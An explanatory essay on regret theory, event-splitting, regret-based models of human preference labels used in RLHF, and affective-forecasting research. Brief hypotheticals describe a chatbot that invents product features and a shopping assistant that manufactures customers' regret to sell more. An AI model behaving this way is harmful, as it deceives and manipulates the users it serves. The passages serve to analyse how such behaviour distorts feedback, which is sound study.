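These figures come from a selected group of students. Bleichrodt and colleagues excluded one who had not understood the task, seven whose answers to a check question did not fit regret theory, and one whose answers repeatedly broke a basic rule of consistency. They dropped four more from the first version, leaving 42 students in one analysis and 46 in the other. They report that stricter or looser limits on the check question would not have changed the conclusions.

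The check question was also meant to distinguish regret theory from prospect theory, a rival account in which people give probabilities distorted weights, which could also explain the upward curve. The remaining students' answers fitted regret theory, but this is weaker evidence because the researchers had kept those students partly for answering that way. With all 54 students included, the result for the first version was ambiguous, because one statistical test found a significant departure from regret theory and another did not.

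The method also provided little information about individuals. Measured by the area under the curve, Q bent upward for 37 of the 42 students in the first version and 41 of the 46 in the second, but the correlation between a student's two exponents was only 0.02. Bleichrodt and colleagues attribute this to measurement error. A developer might use such numbers to describe a typical person, but could not use them to adjust one user's choices for her own aversion to regret.

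### The effect of splitting an event in two

Much of the early support for regret theory came from experiments that changed how payoffs lined up across states while keeping each option's own payoffs and probabilities the same. The trouble is that realigning the payoffs often changed the number of columns in the table that participants saw. Suppose bet A pays $20 with a probability of 40%, and bet B pays $15 with a probability of 60%. An experimenter can arrange B's payoffs in two ways:

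| | 40% | 20% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bet A | $20 | 0 | 0 |
| Bet B, never pays when A pays | 0 | $15 | $15 |
| Bet B, always pays when A pays | $15 | $15 | 0 |

With squared differences, regret theory predicts that the preference between A and B reverses depending on how their prizes overlap. When the prizes never coincide, the sum is 0.4 × 20² − 0.6 × 15² = 25, which favours A. When B pays whenever A does, the sum is 0.4 × 5² − 0.2 × 15² = −35, which favours B.

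In the first arrangement, however, an experimenter would naturally merge the last two columns into one column of 60%. B's $15 would then appear once in the first arrangement and twice in the second. If people give more weight to a payoff because they see it more often, B will gain support in the second arrangement even if nobody is thinking about regret. Economists call this an event-splitting effect. Keeping all three columns in both arrangements, as in the table above, removes the problem.

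Starmer and Sugden (1993), in *Testing for juxtaposition and event-splitting effects*, tested the two explanations separately and concluded that event-splitting was largely responsible for the effects in earlier experiments. Sugden was one of the founders of regret theory, so the test was unlikely to be biased against it. According to Loewenfeld and Zheng (2024), in *Salience or event-splitting?*, the effects that regret theory predicts became much weaker and were no longer statistically significant once the 1993 experiment controlled for event-splitting. Humphrey (1995) reached the same conclusion whether or not participants had complete information.

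The display effect can be large. In *Event-Splitting in Choice under Risk*, Guhling and Römeis (2026) ran a preregistered online experiment with 400 people and real payments. They split the column for the state in which the safer of two bets did better into two columns, without changing any payoff or the state's total probability. This raised the share of people choosing the safer bet by about 19.5 percentage points. A second split added another 6 or 7 points, and further splits added little. The effect was about 9 points smaller when part of the divided column moved to the far right of the table.

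Loewenfeld and Zheng found the same problem in recent work on salience theory, which holds that people pay most attention to states where the payoffs differ sharply. Salience theory makes the same predictions as regret theory for choices between two options. Once Loewenfeld and Zheng controlled for event-splitting, they found no consistent evidence that the alignment of payoffs affected choices.

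The evidence for actual cycles is also disputed. Many experiments have found the cycles that regret theory predicts, but Bleichrodt and colleagues note that other researchers have often looked for them without success. Starmer and Sugden later judged anticipated regret the best explanation, but they also found that small changes in presentation affected the cycles. Humphrey (1998) replied in *Non-transitive Choice* that event-splitting explains this sensitivity better.

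This criticism applies to some of the evidence more than the rest. Bleichrodt and colleagues designed their bets to avoid event-splitting, so event-splitting can't explain the curve they measured, but Loewenfeld and Zheng point out that this kind of study doesn't directly test whether alignment matters. The feedback experiments changed what people expected to learn later rather than how the payoffs lined up. They support the broad claim that people avoid situations where they expect regret, but they don't establish that people add up squared differences state by state. A developer who finds a cycle in pairwise choices should check how the options were displayed before concluding that regret caused it.

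### Regret and disappointment

Regret comes from comparing an outcome with what another option would have given in the same state of the world, while disappointment comes from comparing it with what the person expected from the option she chose. *On bad decisions and disconfirmed expectancies*, by Zeelenberg, van Dijk and colleagues, links regret to bad decisions and disappointment to unmet expectations.

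Suppose someone takes bet A rather than bet B, and the die shows a 3. She gets $1, which is A's average payoff, so she has no cause for disappointment. But B would have paid $2, so she may feel regret. Disappointment doesn't require a rejected option. In Bell's example, winning $10,000 in a lottery is more pleasant if it was the largest prize than if it was the smallest.

The difference matters for a reward model because disappointment still allows each option to have a single score. In a simple theory of disappointment, the value of a bet depends on its own payoffs and on how far each one falls short of the bet's average. The three die bets have the same payoffs, so they have the same value, and preferences among them can't form a cycle. A Bradley-Terry score can represent someone who prefers a safe bet to a risky one with a higher average payoff because they hate disappointment, but it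 can't represent a preference for A that depends on whether the alternative is B or C.

Regret and disappointment can both lead people to pay for certainty, so choices under risk don't always show which feeling influenced them. In *Testing for Regret and Disappointment in Choice under Uncertainty*, Loomes and Sugden (1987) observe that much of the evidence against expected utility theory came from experiments designed with that theory in mind. Those experiments did not test regret or disappointment directly, so Loomes and Sugden designed one to compare the importance of the two feelings.

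Complaints are ambiguous in the same way. If a buyer gives her new television two stars, she may mean that it is worse than the shop's chatbot led her to expect, or that she should have bought a different one. Better products would address both complaints, while more modest promises would address only the first.

### A bias to remove or part of what a person values

Suppose a man has played the same lottery numbers every week for twenty years. He knows the tickets are a poor investment, but he keeps buying them because he couldn't bear to see his numbers come up in a week when he hadn't played. An adviser trained on his choices would learn that he values lottery tickets, while one that corrected for anticipated regret would tell him to stop buying them.

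Bell's paper suggests a defence of the man. Bell argued that expected utility theory may appear to fail because money doesn't fully describe an outcome. Winning nothing and knowing that one missed a fortune is worse than just winning nothing. If the man really would be miserable, paying a little each week to avoid that risk is no more irrational than paying extra for a quiet hotel room. It is also reasonable for him to care whether he will see the results, because he can avoid the misery if he never sees them.

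The same defence covers the die bets. Getting $2 when the alternative would have paid nothing is a different experience from getting $2 when it would have paid $1. If these count as different outcomes, the woman who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A isn't contradicting herself. But if this defence has no limits, someone could use it to excuse any inconsistency by describing the outcomes more finely. It should apply only when there is some evidence that the person experiences the difference and cares about it.

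Critics can object that cyclic preferences leave a person open to exploitation, but this objection is weaker than it looks. Someone who holds bet B might pay a cent to exchange it for A, another to exchange A for C, and a third to exchange C for B, ending up with her original bet and three cents poorer. However, she may notice what is happening, and when she can see all three bets together, she has no obvious reason to favour any of them. *Some implications of a more general form of regret theory* (Loomes and Sugden, 1987) extended the theory to choices among three or more options because cyclic pairwise preferences don't determine what a person will choose from the whole set.

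A more serious objection is that other people can create the regret. A lottery company could write to everyone on a street to tell them what they would have won with a ticket. This would make tickets more attractive without improving anyone's odds, and residents would be paying to avoid a feeling that the company had threatened to cause. A shopping assistant could similarly promise to show customers every bargain they had passed up. If a developer treats the resulting purchases as evidence of what customers value, the assistant gets credit for meeting a need that it created. People may also overestimate how much regret they would feel and so pay too much to avoid it.

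Event-splitting is much easier to classify. Nobody's life goes better or worse because a table shows a 60% chance in two columns instead of one, so a developer can remove that effect without overruling anything a person cares about. Anticipated regret deserves more weight when the person choosing will live with the result, would learn about the alternative anyway, and still wants to avoid the regret after thinking about it. The lottery player may meet all three conditions. But his choice is much weaker evidence of what he values when a company has arranged the feedback to sell something.

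A paid annotator who gives a pairwise label on two pieces of investment advice won't own either investment. If she prefers the cautious answer because she imagines regretting a loss, she is guessing at the user's regret or substituting her own. The user may also never learn how the other investment performed.

Reactions to outcomes don't automatically remove the problem, since they can include regret that people actually feel. Loomes and Sugden's original theory included a quantity that would exclude this regret, called choiceless utility, which is the utility a person would get from an outcome she experienced without having chosen it. Winning a television in a draw comes closer to this condition than picking one out.

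## Pairwise labels interpreted as judgements of regret

Developers also use pairwise choices to train robots and game-playing systems. The labeller watches two short clips of behaviour (segments) and marks the better one. Developers usually assume that she favours the clip in which the system collects more reward. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose instead that she judges how far each clip falls short of the best available behaviour. Machine-learning researchers call that shortfall regret, though the labeller needn't feel anything and has no decision of her own to regret.

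### Two clips with the same reward

The usual model of pairwise labels, the partial-return model, puts the total reward in each clip into the Bradley-Terry formula and ignores whatever happens after the clip ends. Knox and colleagues illustrate the problem with a grid on which every step gives a reward of −1 until the agent reaches a goal. They compare two clips of two steps each, one in which the agent walks towards the goal and one in which it walks away. Most people would presumably prefer the first, but the model predicts an even split because both clips have a partial return of −2.

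The regret model also counts where the clip ends. Let V* be the total reward still to come from a given state if the agent behaves as well as possible from then on. When every action has a certain result, the regret of a step is

regret = V*(start state) − [reward + V*(next state)]

Adding up the regrets of a clip's steps cancels the values of the states in between, so the same formula works for a whole clip, using its total reward and its final state. Suppose both clips start five steps from the goal, where V* is −5, and both have a total reward of −2. The first ends three steps from the goal, so its regret is −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0. The second ends seven steps away, so its regret is −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4. The Bradley-Terry formula then gives the first clip about a 98% chance of being chosen.

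Regret is harder to define when outcomes depend on chance. Suppose a safe action gives a reward of 0, and a risky one gives 11 or −10 with equal probability. The risky action is the better choice because its average reward is 0.5, but someone who takes it may still get −10. Knox and colleagues therefore compare V* with the action's expected value rather than with what happened. The risky action then has a regret of 0 whichever reward follows, and the safe one has a regret of 0.5. Researchers call the negative of this regret the optimal advantage, which is 0 for the best action in a state and below 0 for any worse one.

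The regret model keeps the Bradley-Terry formula and changes only the meaning of the score. It differs from the regret theory of Bell, Loomes and Sugden, in which a person compares an option with the one she rejected and her preferences can form a cycle. In the regret model, a clip's score is relative to the best available behaviour, so it stays the same whatever clip appears beside it, and the scores can't produce a cycle.

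### How people judged a delivery van

To test the two models, Knox and colleagues recruited people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks. Participants watched a van on a grid of 100 cells. It earned 50 for reaching its destination and lost 50 for hitting a sheep, with smaller amounts for road surfaces, coins and roadblocks. The researchers explained these rewards as sums of money and let participants drive the van. Each participant then compared 40 to 50 pairs of clips. Removing people who had misunderstood the task or weren't paying attention left 1,812 labels from 50 people.

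Each model's score is its average penalty on labels it had not seen, so lower is better. Guessing scores 0.69, the partial-return model scored 0.62, and the regret model scored 0.57. This means the partial-return model typically gave a probability of roughly 54% to the choice a person made, and the regret model roughly 57%. The regret model was better, but it left most of the variation in people's choices unexplained.

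Pairs with the same difference in partial return give more direct evidence. Among these, people still tended to prefer the clip that improved the van's position more, with a correlation of at least 0.3, so their preferences depended on more than the reward within the clips.

The researchers also learned reward functions from the labels and checked how well a van would drive if it maximised them. With about 180 labels or more, both models always led to near-optimal driving. With between 18 and 90 labels, the regret model did so more often. If anything, the comparison favoured the partial-return model, because the researchers had collected some of the labels specifically to help it.

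Two features of the experiment limit what it shows about chatbots. Participants knew the rewards and had practised the task, so they could predict the consequences of a move far better than an annotator can predict those of investment advice. Each move also had only one possible result, so a bad decision always left the van worse off, and the labels can't show whether people were judging the decision or the prospects it led to.

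### What unlimited labels would reveal

Knox and colleagues also prove that, under the regret model, a developer with unlimited labels could find a reward function with the same best behaviours as the one behind the labels. Clips with no mistakes have a regret of 0 and so rank above all others. These clips show which actions are best in each state, which is all an agent needs to know to behave optimally.

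They prove that the partial-return model can fail in three situations. One is when labellers make no random errors. In the gamble above, such labellers would rank winning first, the safe option second and losing third, whether the prize was 11 or 9. But the gamble is worth taking only when the prize is 11. Random errors help because people make them less often when the difference between two outcomes is large, so the error rate gives information about the size of the prize.

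The second failure occurs when the agent's actions affect how long a task lasts. Adding 2 to the reward for every step raises the totals of two equally long clips by the same amount, so the predicted labels stay the same. On the grid, however, it turns a penalty of 1 per step into a reward of 1, so the best behaviour is to avoid the goal forever.

The third concerns the discount factor, which sets how much less a later reward counts than an immediate one. If each clip shows a single action, partial-return labels contain no information about the discount factor. This matters for language models because an annotator usually judges a single reply.

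The positive result has demanding assumptions. The labels must cover every possible pair of clips infinitely often, and they must come from the regret model, so labellers have to recognise the best behaviour when they see it, apart from random errors. The goal can be recovered only once someone has assumed how people turn goals into judgements, as expected from Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem.

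### When a learned advantage serves as a reward

If people do judge by regret, most developers have been using the wrong model of preferences, yet their systems work. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) offers an explanation. A developer who fits the partial-return model to regret-based labels believes she is learning a reward for each action, but she is actually learning an estimate of the action's optimal advantage.

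The mistake would be harmless if the estimate were perfect. The best action in every state would score 0 and the rest would score less, so an agent that maximised its total score would behave correctly. It would also learn faster, because each score would show immediately whether the action was right.

Real estimates of advantage contain errors, and labels on equally long clips can't rule out a constant added to every estimate. On the grid, a step towards the goal has an advantage of 0 and a step away has an advantage of −2. If the developer adds 1.5 to both, the scores become 1.5 and −0.5 and fit those labels equally well. But an agent that treats these scores as rewards now gains 1 each time it steps away and back, so it can collect an unlimited total by repeating this and never reach the goal. If every such loop loses points, the agent has the opposite bias and will end a task even when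 it ought to continue.

The 2023 paper compares this use of the scores with a simpler one, in which the agent takes the highest-scoring action in each state. Adding a constant doesn't affect the simpler method. The two methods performed differently in only 75 of 1,080 simulated runs, and in 73 of those, predictions based on the loops correctly identified the better method. Developers can reduce the problem by extending the training clips past the end of a task with steps that have a reward of 0. This moves the best score in each state closer to 0, but not all the way.

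### The same training with a different meaning

A good reply may help only later in a conversation. Suppose the shopper asks which television to buy, and the chatbot replies by asking what resolution she needs. That reply doesn't help her choose yet, but it should lead to better advice in the next turn.

Standard RLHF trains the assistant to give the reply with the highest score, as if nothing after that reply mattered. If the score is a reward, this amounts to setting the discount factor to 0, which Knox and colleagues consider an unexplained decision. Interpreting the score as an optimal advantage removes the need for this assumption without changing the training code. Choosing the highest-scoring reply is then the right rule, because the annotator has already taken the rest of the conversation into account.

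The idea that annotators judge replies by regret is attractive, but labels on single replies can't confirm it. The talk *Your RLHF fine-tuning is Secretly Applying a Regret Preference* presents it as a hypothesis, along with the idea that engineers apply the regret model without knowing it. The human evidence comes from a task involving vans, not from conversations. The interpretation would make a practical difference if annotators compared several turns at once. With a discount factor of 0, the partial-return model would then ignore every reply after the first, while the regret model would count them all.

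Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models*, build regret into the training. They argue that a person who reads half a solution imagines how it will continue and what the writer could have done instead. Their method, RePO, measures a step's regret as the value of the best possible continuation minus the value of taking that step and then continuing as the model that wrote the text would.

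RePO extends direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains an assistant on pairs of answers without a separate reward model. DPO scores a step by how much more likely the assistant is to write it than the starting model was. RePO adds a term for how far the rest of the answer departs from what the ideal assistant would write. Kim and colleagues tested it on small models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They also compared it with KTO, a method that draws on prospect theory and learns from separate "good" and "bad" labels. In the table, AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard are tests in which another AI model judges the answers, while GSM8K and MATH are sets of math problems. All figures are percentages.

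| Test and model size | DPO | KTO | RePO |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for length, 1.7 billion | 23.9 | 34.7 | 36.6 |
| Arena-Hard, 1.7 billion | 23.4 | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Arena-Hard, 4 billion | 44.5 | 63.9 | 60.1 |
| GSM8K, 1.7 billion | 77.3 | 79.7 | 80.5 |
| GSM8K, 4 billion | 87.9 | 90.8 | 90.6 |
| MATH, 4 billion | 56.7 | 67.4 | 65.5 |

RePO beat DPO on most tests, but KTO was often as good or better, especially with the larger model. Kim and colleagues also cut the endings off correct solutions and trained on extra pairs that marked the cut versions as worse. With the smaller model, this raised DPO's GSM8K score from 72.6 to 77.7 and left RePO's almost unchanged. They conclude that RePO already handles unfinished solutions with suitable caution. But DPO scored 77.3 in the paper's main results without the extra pairs, so the 5.1-point improvement is about as large as the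 4.7-point gap between the paper's two DPO scores without them.

These results are also weak evidence about how people judge. The roughly 16,000 pairs for general questions were synthetic, and in the 69,000 pairs for mathematics the preferred answer was simply the correct one. RePO may be a good training method even if human annotators never think about regret.

### Teaching people to label by a chosen rule

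Another approach is to choose a model first and then get people to follow it. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tried this with the delivery van. They showed people either the partial return or the regret of each clip, with about 40 people in each group. Labels became more consistent with whichever number people saw, although nobody told them to use it. Real developers couldn't do this, because computing the numbers requires the reward function they are trying to learn from the labels.

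Training people is more practical. After lessons in calculating either regret or partial return, groups of ten followed the corresponding model more closely than an untrained group did. Labels from the group trained in regret led to better learned rewards, but labels from the group trained in partial return led to comparatively poor ones, which Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute to the partial return model's failure to identify the reward.

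In a later experiment, participants learned the rules with the van and then gave labels on a spaceship game with different rewards. Training in partial return carried over to the new game, but training in regret did not. Participants in the regret group reported more trouble concentrating, so they may have been tired. They also had less room to change, since untrained people already followed the regret model fairly closely.

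The lightest intervention was to change the question. One group saw "Which path has better immediate outcomes?", another saw "Which path reflects better decision-making?", and a third saw the neutral "Which path do you prefer?" With nine people per group, the first wording moved labels slightly but significantly towards partial return, and the second had no significant effect. In a version with tunnels that sent the van to random places, the question "Which path do you prefer to start with?" was meant to make people consider where the van ended up, but it significantly moved labels towards judging the decision.

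The statistical tests compared individual labels, and labels from the same person tend to be similar, so results from groups of nine or ten are less certain than the reported significance suggests. Still, the wording of a question can change what a label means. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest collecting both partial-return and regret labels. For a lottery, the first would show that winning is better than losing, and the second that buying the ticket was a mistake.

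### Labels depend on the labeller's predictions

A clip doesn't show V*, so a labeller who takes the future into account has to predict it. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, show how a wrong prediction can be mistaken for a strange goal. Suppose a robot is searching for treasure, and the labeller wrongly believes that it can leave the grid on the left and reappear on the right, next to the treasure. She therefore prefers a clip in which it heads left. A developer who uses the regret model and assumes that she knows the layout will conclude that she wants the robot at the left edge.

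Their alternative scores a clip by its reward plus the labeller's own estimate of what will follow, and learns the two parts separately. In a simulation on a 25-cell grid, two labellers had the same goal but different beliefs about the walls. The method recovered the shared goal from either set of labels, but needed roughly 15,000 comparisons to reduce the typical error to a tenth of the reward scale. Both simulated labellers followed the assumed formula, which real people might not. The model in *SP3O* (2026) also includes future value, but makes fewer assumptions than the regret model.

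Separating goals from beliefs in this way would be useful for chatbots, but labels on single replies don't allow it, because every score is the sum of the reply's immediate merit and the annotator's forecast of its consequences.

The forecast also has to account for the system's own abilities. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer, safer one. The cliff road is better for a perfect driver, but a labeller who prefers it may be training a car that will drive off the edge. In simulations, an agent that moved at random half the time averaged a return of −8.45 with labels that assumed perfect control and −7.36 with labels that assumed the right amount of error. Accurate beliefs usually gave the best results, but when the agent moved at random a tenth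 of the time, labels that assumed perfect control did better.

Dandekar and colleagues also tested whether such beliefs affect real labels. They showed one group a video of a self-driving car behaving well and another a video of the car drifting across lanes and crashing. Both groups then compared the same kinds of clips, all showing legal driving. Among the 46 people analysed in each group, those who had seen the crashes chose cautious driving more often (p = 0.015). The effect was small, and neither group differed significantly from a third that saw no video. The analysis also used only answers that people gave with extreme confidence. Even so, the result is direct evidence that a label can depend on what the labeller expects to happen after the clip.

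The shopper's false reply shows what happens when the labeller's expectation is wrong. With the numbers used earlier, a labeller who believes the false reply assigns it 0.90 less regret than the honest reply, so the formula gives it a 71% chance of being preferred. If she predicted the outcomes accurately, she would assign it 1 more regret than the honest reply, and its chance would fall to 27%. She is thinking about consequences and wants the same thing in both cases.

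Dandekar and colleagues recommend showing labellers typical examples of the system's current behaviour before they start. These examples might show that the chatbot often invents product features, which would make a labeller more suspicious of a confident answer. She would still have to check the specifications or see how the purchase turned out to know that this answer was false.

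## Errors in predicting how an outcome will feel

A shopper who knows every specification of a television can still be wrong about how much she will enjoy it. Psychologists call predictions of one's own feelings affective forecasts. People often choose the option they expect to leave them happier or less regretful, so a reward model trained on their choices learns from these forecasts.

Happier Lives Institute's *Affective forecasting* (2022), a review of the research, concludes that people usually predict correctly whether an event will feel good or bad, but are much less accurate about how strongly they will feel. They tend to expect a stronger and longer reaction than the one they have, an error known as the impact bias. An error like this can change a choice between two options only if it affects one option more than the other. Someone who expects each of two holidays to be twice as enjoyable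 as it turns out to be will still book the better one.

### How forecasts go wrong

In *Why the brain talks to itself*, Gilbert and Wilson (2009) say that people predict how an event will feel by imagining it and using their emotional reaction as a guide. For example, someone considering a job in another city might picture her farewell party, feel sad, and conclude that she would be unhappy there. Her prediction will be wrong if she left something important out of what she imagined, or if her sadness has another cause.

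People usually imagine the event and little else, which psychologists call focalism. *Using emotion to guide decisions* (2023) gives the example of someone looking forward to a beach holiday who pictures the sunset but not the sunburn or the wet, sandy clothes. In *Forecasting and Backcasting* (2009), Ebert, Gilbert and Wilson asked students to imagine winning $1,000 towards their car expenses and to predict their general mood one or two weeks later. Of the 93 students who wrote down their thoughts, 39 mentioned only the prize. Predictions for one and two weeks ahead did not differ significantly.

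The order of the questions affected the forecasts, however. Some students first predicted their mood at the moment of winning, and their later forecasts averaged 6.85 on a nine-point scale. Others first predicted their mood in a week or two without any mention of the prize, and theirs averaged 7.73. Both groups had the same information when they made the final prediction.

People also underestimate how well they will cope. After a bad outcome they find reasons to mind it less. *Decisions and Revisions* (Gilbert and Ebert, 2002) compares these habits to an immune system, and failing to anticipate their effect is called immune neglect. In one experiment it describes, people who received an unflattering personality assessment were less upset if it came from a computer than from a clinician, presumably because a computer's assessment is easier to dismiss. People who only predicted their reactions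 expected to be equally upset either way, so they missed a reason to prefer the computer.

A person's current state can distort a forecast as well. The economists George Loewenstein, Ted O'Donoghue and Matthew Rabin call this projection bias. In their simplest model, the prediction is a weighted average:

predicted value = (1 − α) × value in the future state + α × value in the present state

If α is 0, the prediction is correct. If α is 1, the person assumes that she will always want what she wants now. Suppose one of the workers who chose a snack a week in advance is hungry and values a Mars bar at 10 and an apple at 6, but next week he won't be hungry and will value them at 4 and 6. If α is ½, he predicts 7 for the Mars bar and 6 for the apple, so he orders the Mars bar. He makes the same mistake whenever α is above ⅓.

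The snack experiment alone gave no reason to call either choice the mistake. Projection bias gives us a reason, if we know how hungry the worker will be and if his enjoyment of the snack is what counts. The same problem could affect feedback on a chatbot. A user who has just argued with her manager may prefer a reply that drafts her resignation letter to one that suggests waiting a day. Her feedback would then reflect her anger as well as her view of the job.

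### Regret after a near miss

The man who bought a lottery ticket every week was paying to avoid regret. Whether the tickets were worth the money depends partly on how much regret he would actually have felt. *Looking forward to looking backward* (Gilbert, Morewedge and colleagues, 2004) compared predicted and actual regret after people narrowly missed something they wanted.

In the first study, students played a game based on the television show *The Price Is Right*. Each student arranged household products by price in two different ways, then chose one arrangement to enter for a prize. A student could lose narrowly, if the rejected arrangement was correct, or clearly, if both were wrong. Students expected to feel more regret after a narrow loss. According to innovations-report's *Regrets, we’ve really had a few*, those who actually lost felt equally little regret in both cases.

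In the other studies, subway riders expected to feel more regret and self-blame if they narrowly missed a train than if they missed it by a wide margin. But riders who had narrowly missed a train reported no more regret than those who had missed one by a wide margin. Gilbert and colleagues suggest that people are better at avoiding self-blame than they realise, and that those who pay to avoid regret may be buying "emotional insurance that they do not actually need".

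This is a reason to doubt the lottery player's forecast, but a missed jackpot is a bigger loss than a missed train and harder to blame on anyone else. A rider can blame the crowd on the stairs and catch another train in a few minutes. The lottery player misses out on a fortune because he didn't play in the one week his usual numbers came up.

Fernandez-Duque and Landers (2008), in *Feeling more regret than I would have imagined*, suspected that the design of the 2004 game had reduced regret. The main prize was a T-shirt worth about $40, but losers received a sticker worth about $1 and did not report their feelings until three minutes after the result. Fernandez-Duque and Landers ran a similar game with a $10 prize. They gave losers nothing and asked about regret immediately. Participants marked their regret on a line 225 millimetres long, and the averages, in millimetres, were:

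| | Imagined the loss | Experienced the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow loss | 104 (19 people) | 146 (18 people) |
| Clear loss | 69 (16 people) | 66 (16 people) |

Among people who actually lost, regret was 79 millimetres higher after a narrow loss than after a clear one. People who imagined losing expected a difference of only 35 millimetres, so this time they underestimated the effect of a near miss.

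The loss also seemed to affect what people did next. In a second game, players won a dollar for each good card they turned over but lost everything if they turned over the one bad card. After turning over as many cards as they had planned, they could stop or try one more. Of those who had experienced a narrow loss, 78% stopped, compared with 33% of those who had imagined one.

The main weakness is that Fernandez-Duque and Landers had assigned the results in advance, and 12 of the 30 students told that they had narrowly lost doubted some part of the procedure. The researchers excluded these 12, whose average regret was 95. Including them would lower the group's average from 146 to about 125, much closer to the average of 104 among people who only imagined narrowly losing. The people who imagined losing also knew there was no prize, so they may not have taken the exercise seriously. To check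 this, the researchers asked a small extra group to predict their regret while playing as real contestants. Their average was even lower, at 87.

Sevdalis and Harvey (2007), in *Biased Forecasting of Postdecisional Affect*, found errors in both directions. People who made reasonably high offers in a negotiation but unexpectedly failed to reach a deal felt less regret than they had predicted. In a second study, students whose coursework marks were higher than they expected felt less joy than they had predicted for that outcome, and marginally more regret. The second result is weak evidence about painful regret, because a student with a better mark than expected has little to regret.

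Sevdalis and Harvey recommend that people give less weight to the regret and joy they anticipate. That seems too general for regret, given the mixed results. Fernandez-Duque and Landers note that studies in natural settings have consistently found that people overestimate their initial regret, while results from laboratory experiments have varied. Results also depend on when researchers ask. Chun, Park and Thomas (2019) found that people felt less regret immediately after eating something unhealthy than they had anticipated, but that their regret later increased. A researcher who asked only immediately after they ate would conclude that they had overestimated their regret.

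### Decisions that can be reversed

Gilbert and Ebert studied a case in which people prefer an option that leaves them less satisfied. They taught 64 Harvard students to take and print photographs. Each student made two prints, kept one and gave up the other. Some could swap the prints during the next few days, and others could not.

The analysis covered 25 students who reported their reactions to the print they kept and 30 who only predicted their reactions. Those who made predictions expected the chance to swap prints to make no difference. But among the students who reported their reactions, those who couldn't swap came to favour their print more than those who could (p = 0.03). Only one student asked to swap. About a week later, after the chance to swap had passed, a similar difference remained, with weaker evidence (p = 0.06).

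Students who knew their decision was final might have chosen more carefully, which could also explain the result. To rule this out, Gilbert and Ebert ran a second experiment in which students learned only after choosing whether they could change their minds. Sixty students ranked nine art posters and then chose either their third or fourth favourite to take home. When students ranked the posters again 15 minutes later, those who had to keep their choice had moved it up by an average of 0.71 places, while those who could exchange it during the next month had moved it down by 0.07. Again, students who only made predictions did not expect the difference.

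Gilbert and Ebert then described the poster experiment to 89 other students and asked which version they would rather take part in. About 66% preferred the version that allowed exchanges, although it had produced less satisfaction.

Gilbert and Ebert attribute this to immune neglect. People who can't change an outcome look for its good points, while people who still can change it go on looking for faults. A buyer who is committed to a small sports car may decide it feels like a space capsule, while one who can return it may keep wondering whether it is too small.

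The evidence is only suggestive. Only 29 students in the poster experiment reported their real reactions, and the result was borderline (p = 0.05). The experiments also involved choices between options that students liked about equally, so nobody risked a serious mistake. Gilbert and Ebert accept that being able to change a decision is valuable when the buyer knows little in advance and could make a terrible mistake. The shopper who needed an 8K television would benefit from a refund even if the return policy encouraged her to find faults.

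An assistant trained on pairwise choices would probably learn to recommend shops that accept returns. That advice would be good for a customer who can't check whether a product meets her needs. But if she is choosing between two posters she likes equally, the same advice could leave her less satisfied, and neither she nor the assistant would be able to identify the cause.

### Why people don't learn from their mistakes

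All their lives, people predict how events will make them feel, and they could compare each prediction with what they later felt. *Why Don't We Learn to Accurately Forecast Feelings?* (Meyvis, Ratner and Levav, 2010) argues that people often misremember their predictions. Someone who expected to be miserable, turned out to be fine, and then remembers having expected to be fine sees no error to correct.

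Before the 2005 Super Bowl, the American football final, students predicted how happy they would be in general five days after the game if their team lost. The analysis covered 19 fans of the losing team who cared about the result. On a seven-point scale, they predicted an average of 3.95 but later reported 4.89. When asked to recall their predictions, they gave an average of 4.47, which made the error look less than half its actual size.

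A similar pattern appeared among 73 supporters of John McCain, who lost the 2008 presidential election to Barack Obama. They had predicted that their happiness would be 1.89 on a nine-point scale if Obama won, but a week after the election they reported 2.73. They remembered predicting 2.44. Some of the voters were asked to recall their prediction before reporting how they felt, to check whether people were just trying to be consistent.

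Misremembered forecasts are only part of the explanation, because people sometimes misremember the experience itself. Meyvis and colleagues describe holidaymakers who enjoyed a bicycle trip less than they had expected, but later remembered enjoying it as much as they had expected. People may also remember an experience accurately but not apply the lesson elsewhere. In another experiment, people learned that the flavour of one jellybean didn't affect their enjoyment of the next. They remembered this correctly, but still expected the previous item to affect their enjoyment of ice cream and songs.

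In two further studies by Meyvis and colleagues, one on an important purchase and one on eating sweets, people were more likely to adjust their next forecast if they remembered the original more accurately or if the researchers reminded them of it. A shopping assistant could help by saving a buyer's prediction and showing it to her when she rates the product. Without the reminder, she may make the same mistake about the next product, even after using this one for months.

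### How large the errors are

Some of the impact bias may come from how researchers ask their questions. In the Super Bowl study, the first question mentioned a loss and asked students to predict their general happiness, but they may have predicted how they would feel about the loss instead. Five days after the game, they rated their general happiness, which also depended on their friends, their coursework and everything else in their lives. The two answers could differ even if every student had correctly predicted how the loss would feel.

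In 2012, Levine, Lench, Kaplan and Safer attributed a large part of the gap between predictions and experiences to this feature of the questionnaires, as *Transformative Experiences, Cognitive Modelling and Affective Forecasting* explains. Their meta-analysis and experiments found that people predict their feelings about an event more accurately than their feelings in general. Timothy Wilson and Daniel Gilbert argued that the bias is real in a 2013 reply, *The impact bias is alive and well*.

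In their election study, Meyvis and colleagues asked voters to predict how they would feel about the result itself, and later to report how they did feel about it. Voters still expected to be unhappier than they were, by just over 10% of the scale's range, compared with about 16% in the Super Bowl study. This fits the idea that the wording increases the error without creating all of it, although the studies also differed in their events and participants.

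The choice of research topics may also have exaggerated the problem. *Discrete and dimensional approaches to affective forecasting errors* (2024) reports that 66% of the articles in two meta-analyses focused on inaccuracy, with words such as "error", "bias" or "failure" in their titles. It describes the overall findings as inconsistent, because they include overestimates, underestimates and accurate forecasts. Many studies also concern unusual events such as elections, and people have little practice in predicting how they will feel about those.

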